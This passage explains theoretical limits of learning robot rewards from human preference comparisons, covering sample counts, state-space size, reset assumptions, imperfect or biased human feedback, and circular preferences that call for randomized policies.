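Experiments show a similar split between the number of answers and the amount of practice needed. Kong and Yang point out that PEBBLE learned complex tasks from hundreds or thousands of answers but needed around a million steps of practice. This difference makes sense because what a person wants a robot to do with a drawer is usually simpler than the physics of an arm opening it.

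The numbers apply less well to robots. Meta-World describes a state with 39 numbers. If each could take only ten values, there would be 10³⁹ states, and a bound that grows with *S*² would be too large to be useful. Bounds based on features avoid this, but someone has to supply the features, and the guarantees don't apply if an important one is missing. Wang and colleagues, like Kong and Yang, allow more general reward functions, as long as a certain measure of complexity is small. Kong and Yang list weighted sums and simple polynomials among the functions that qualify, but not the neural networks that most robots use.

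Most of these proofs also assume that every attempt begins in the same state or in one drawn from the same probability distribution. Resetting a simulator takes almost no time, but if a physical arm takes 10 seconds per attempt and someone takes 20 seconds to put everything back, 10,000 attempts take about 83 hours. The theorems don't apply to a robot that practises without resets, and such a robot can also get stuck, like the one that pushed a bowl into a corner.

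The proofs allow for mistakes, but mostly random ones that average out. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) models a person who also has a slightly wrong idea of the true reward. The robot starts with this person's old comparisons and then asks for new ones. It ended up with a better policy when it knew how competent the person was. But if the person's idea of the reward never changes, the robot only learns that mistaken idea more precisely by asking more questions.

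*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) studies learning from several sources whose answers deviate from the true reward. It assumes a limit on the total deviation and proves that some of the resulting regret is unavoidable.

People may even have circular preferences, such as preferring a fast pull to a quiet one, a quiet pull to a gentle one, and a gentle pull to a fast one. No reward function fits such preferences, so Wang and colleagues look for a policy that would win at least half of its comparisons against any other. Such a policy always exists, but it may have to choose at random. If the three preferences are equally strong and these are the only options, the robot would use each kind of pull a third of the time.
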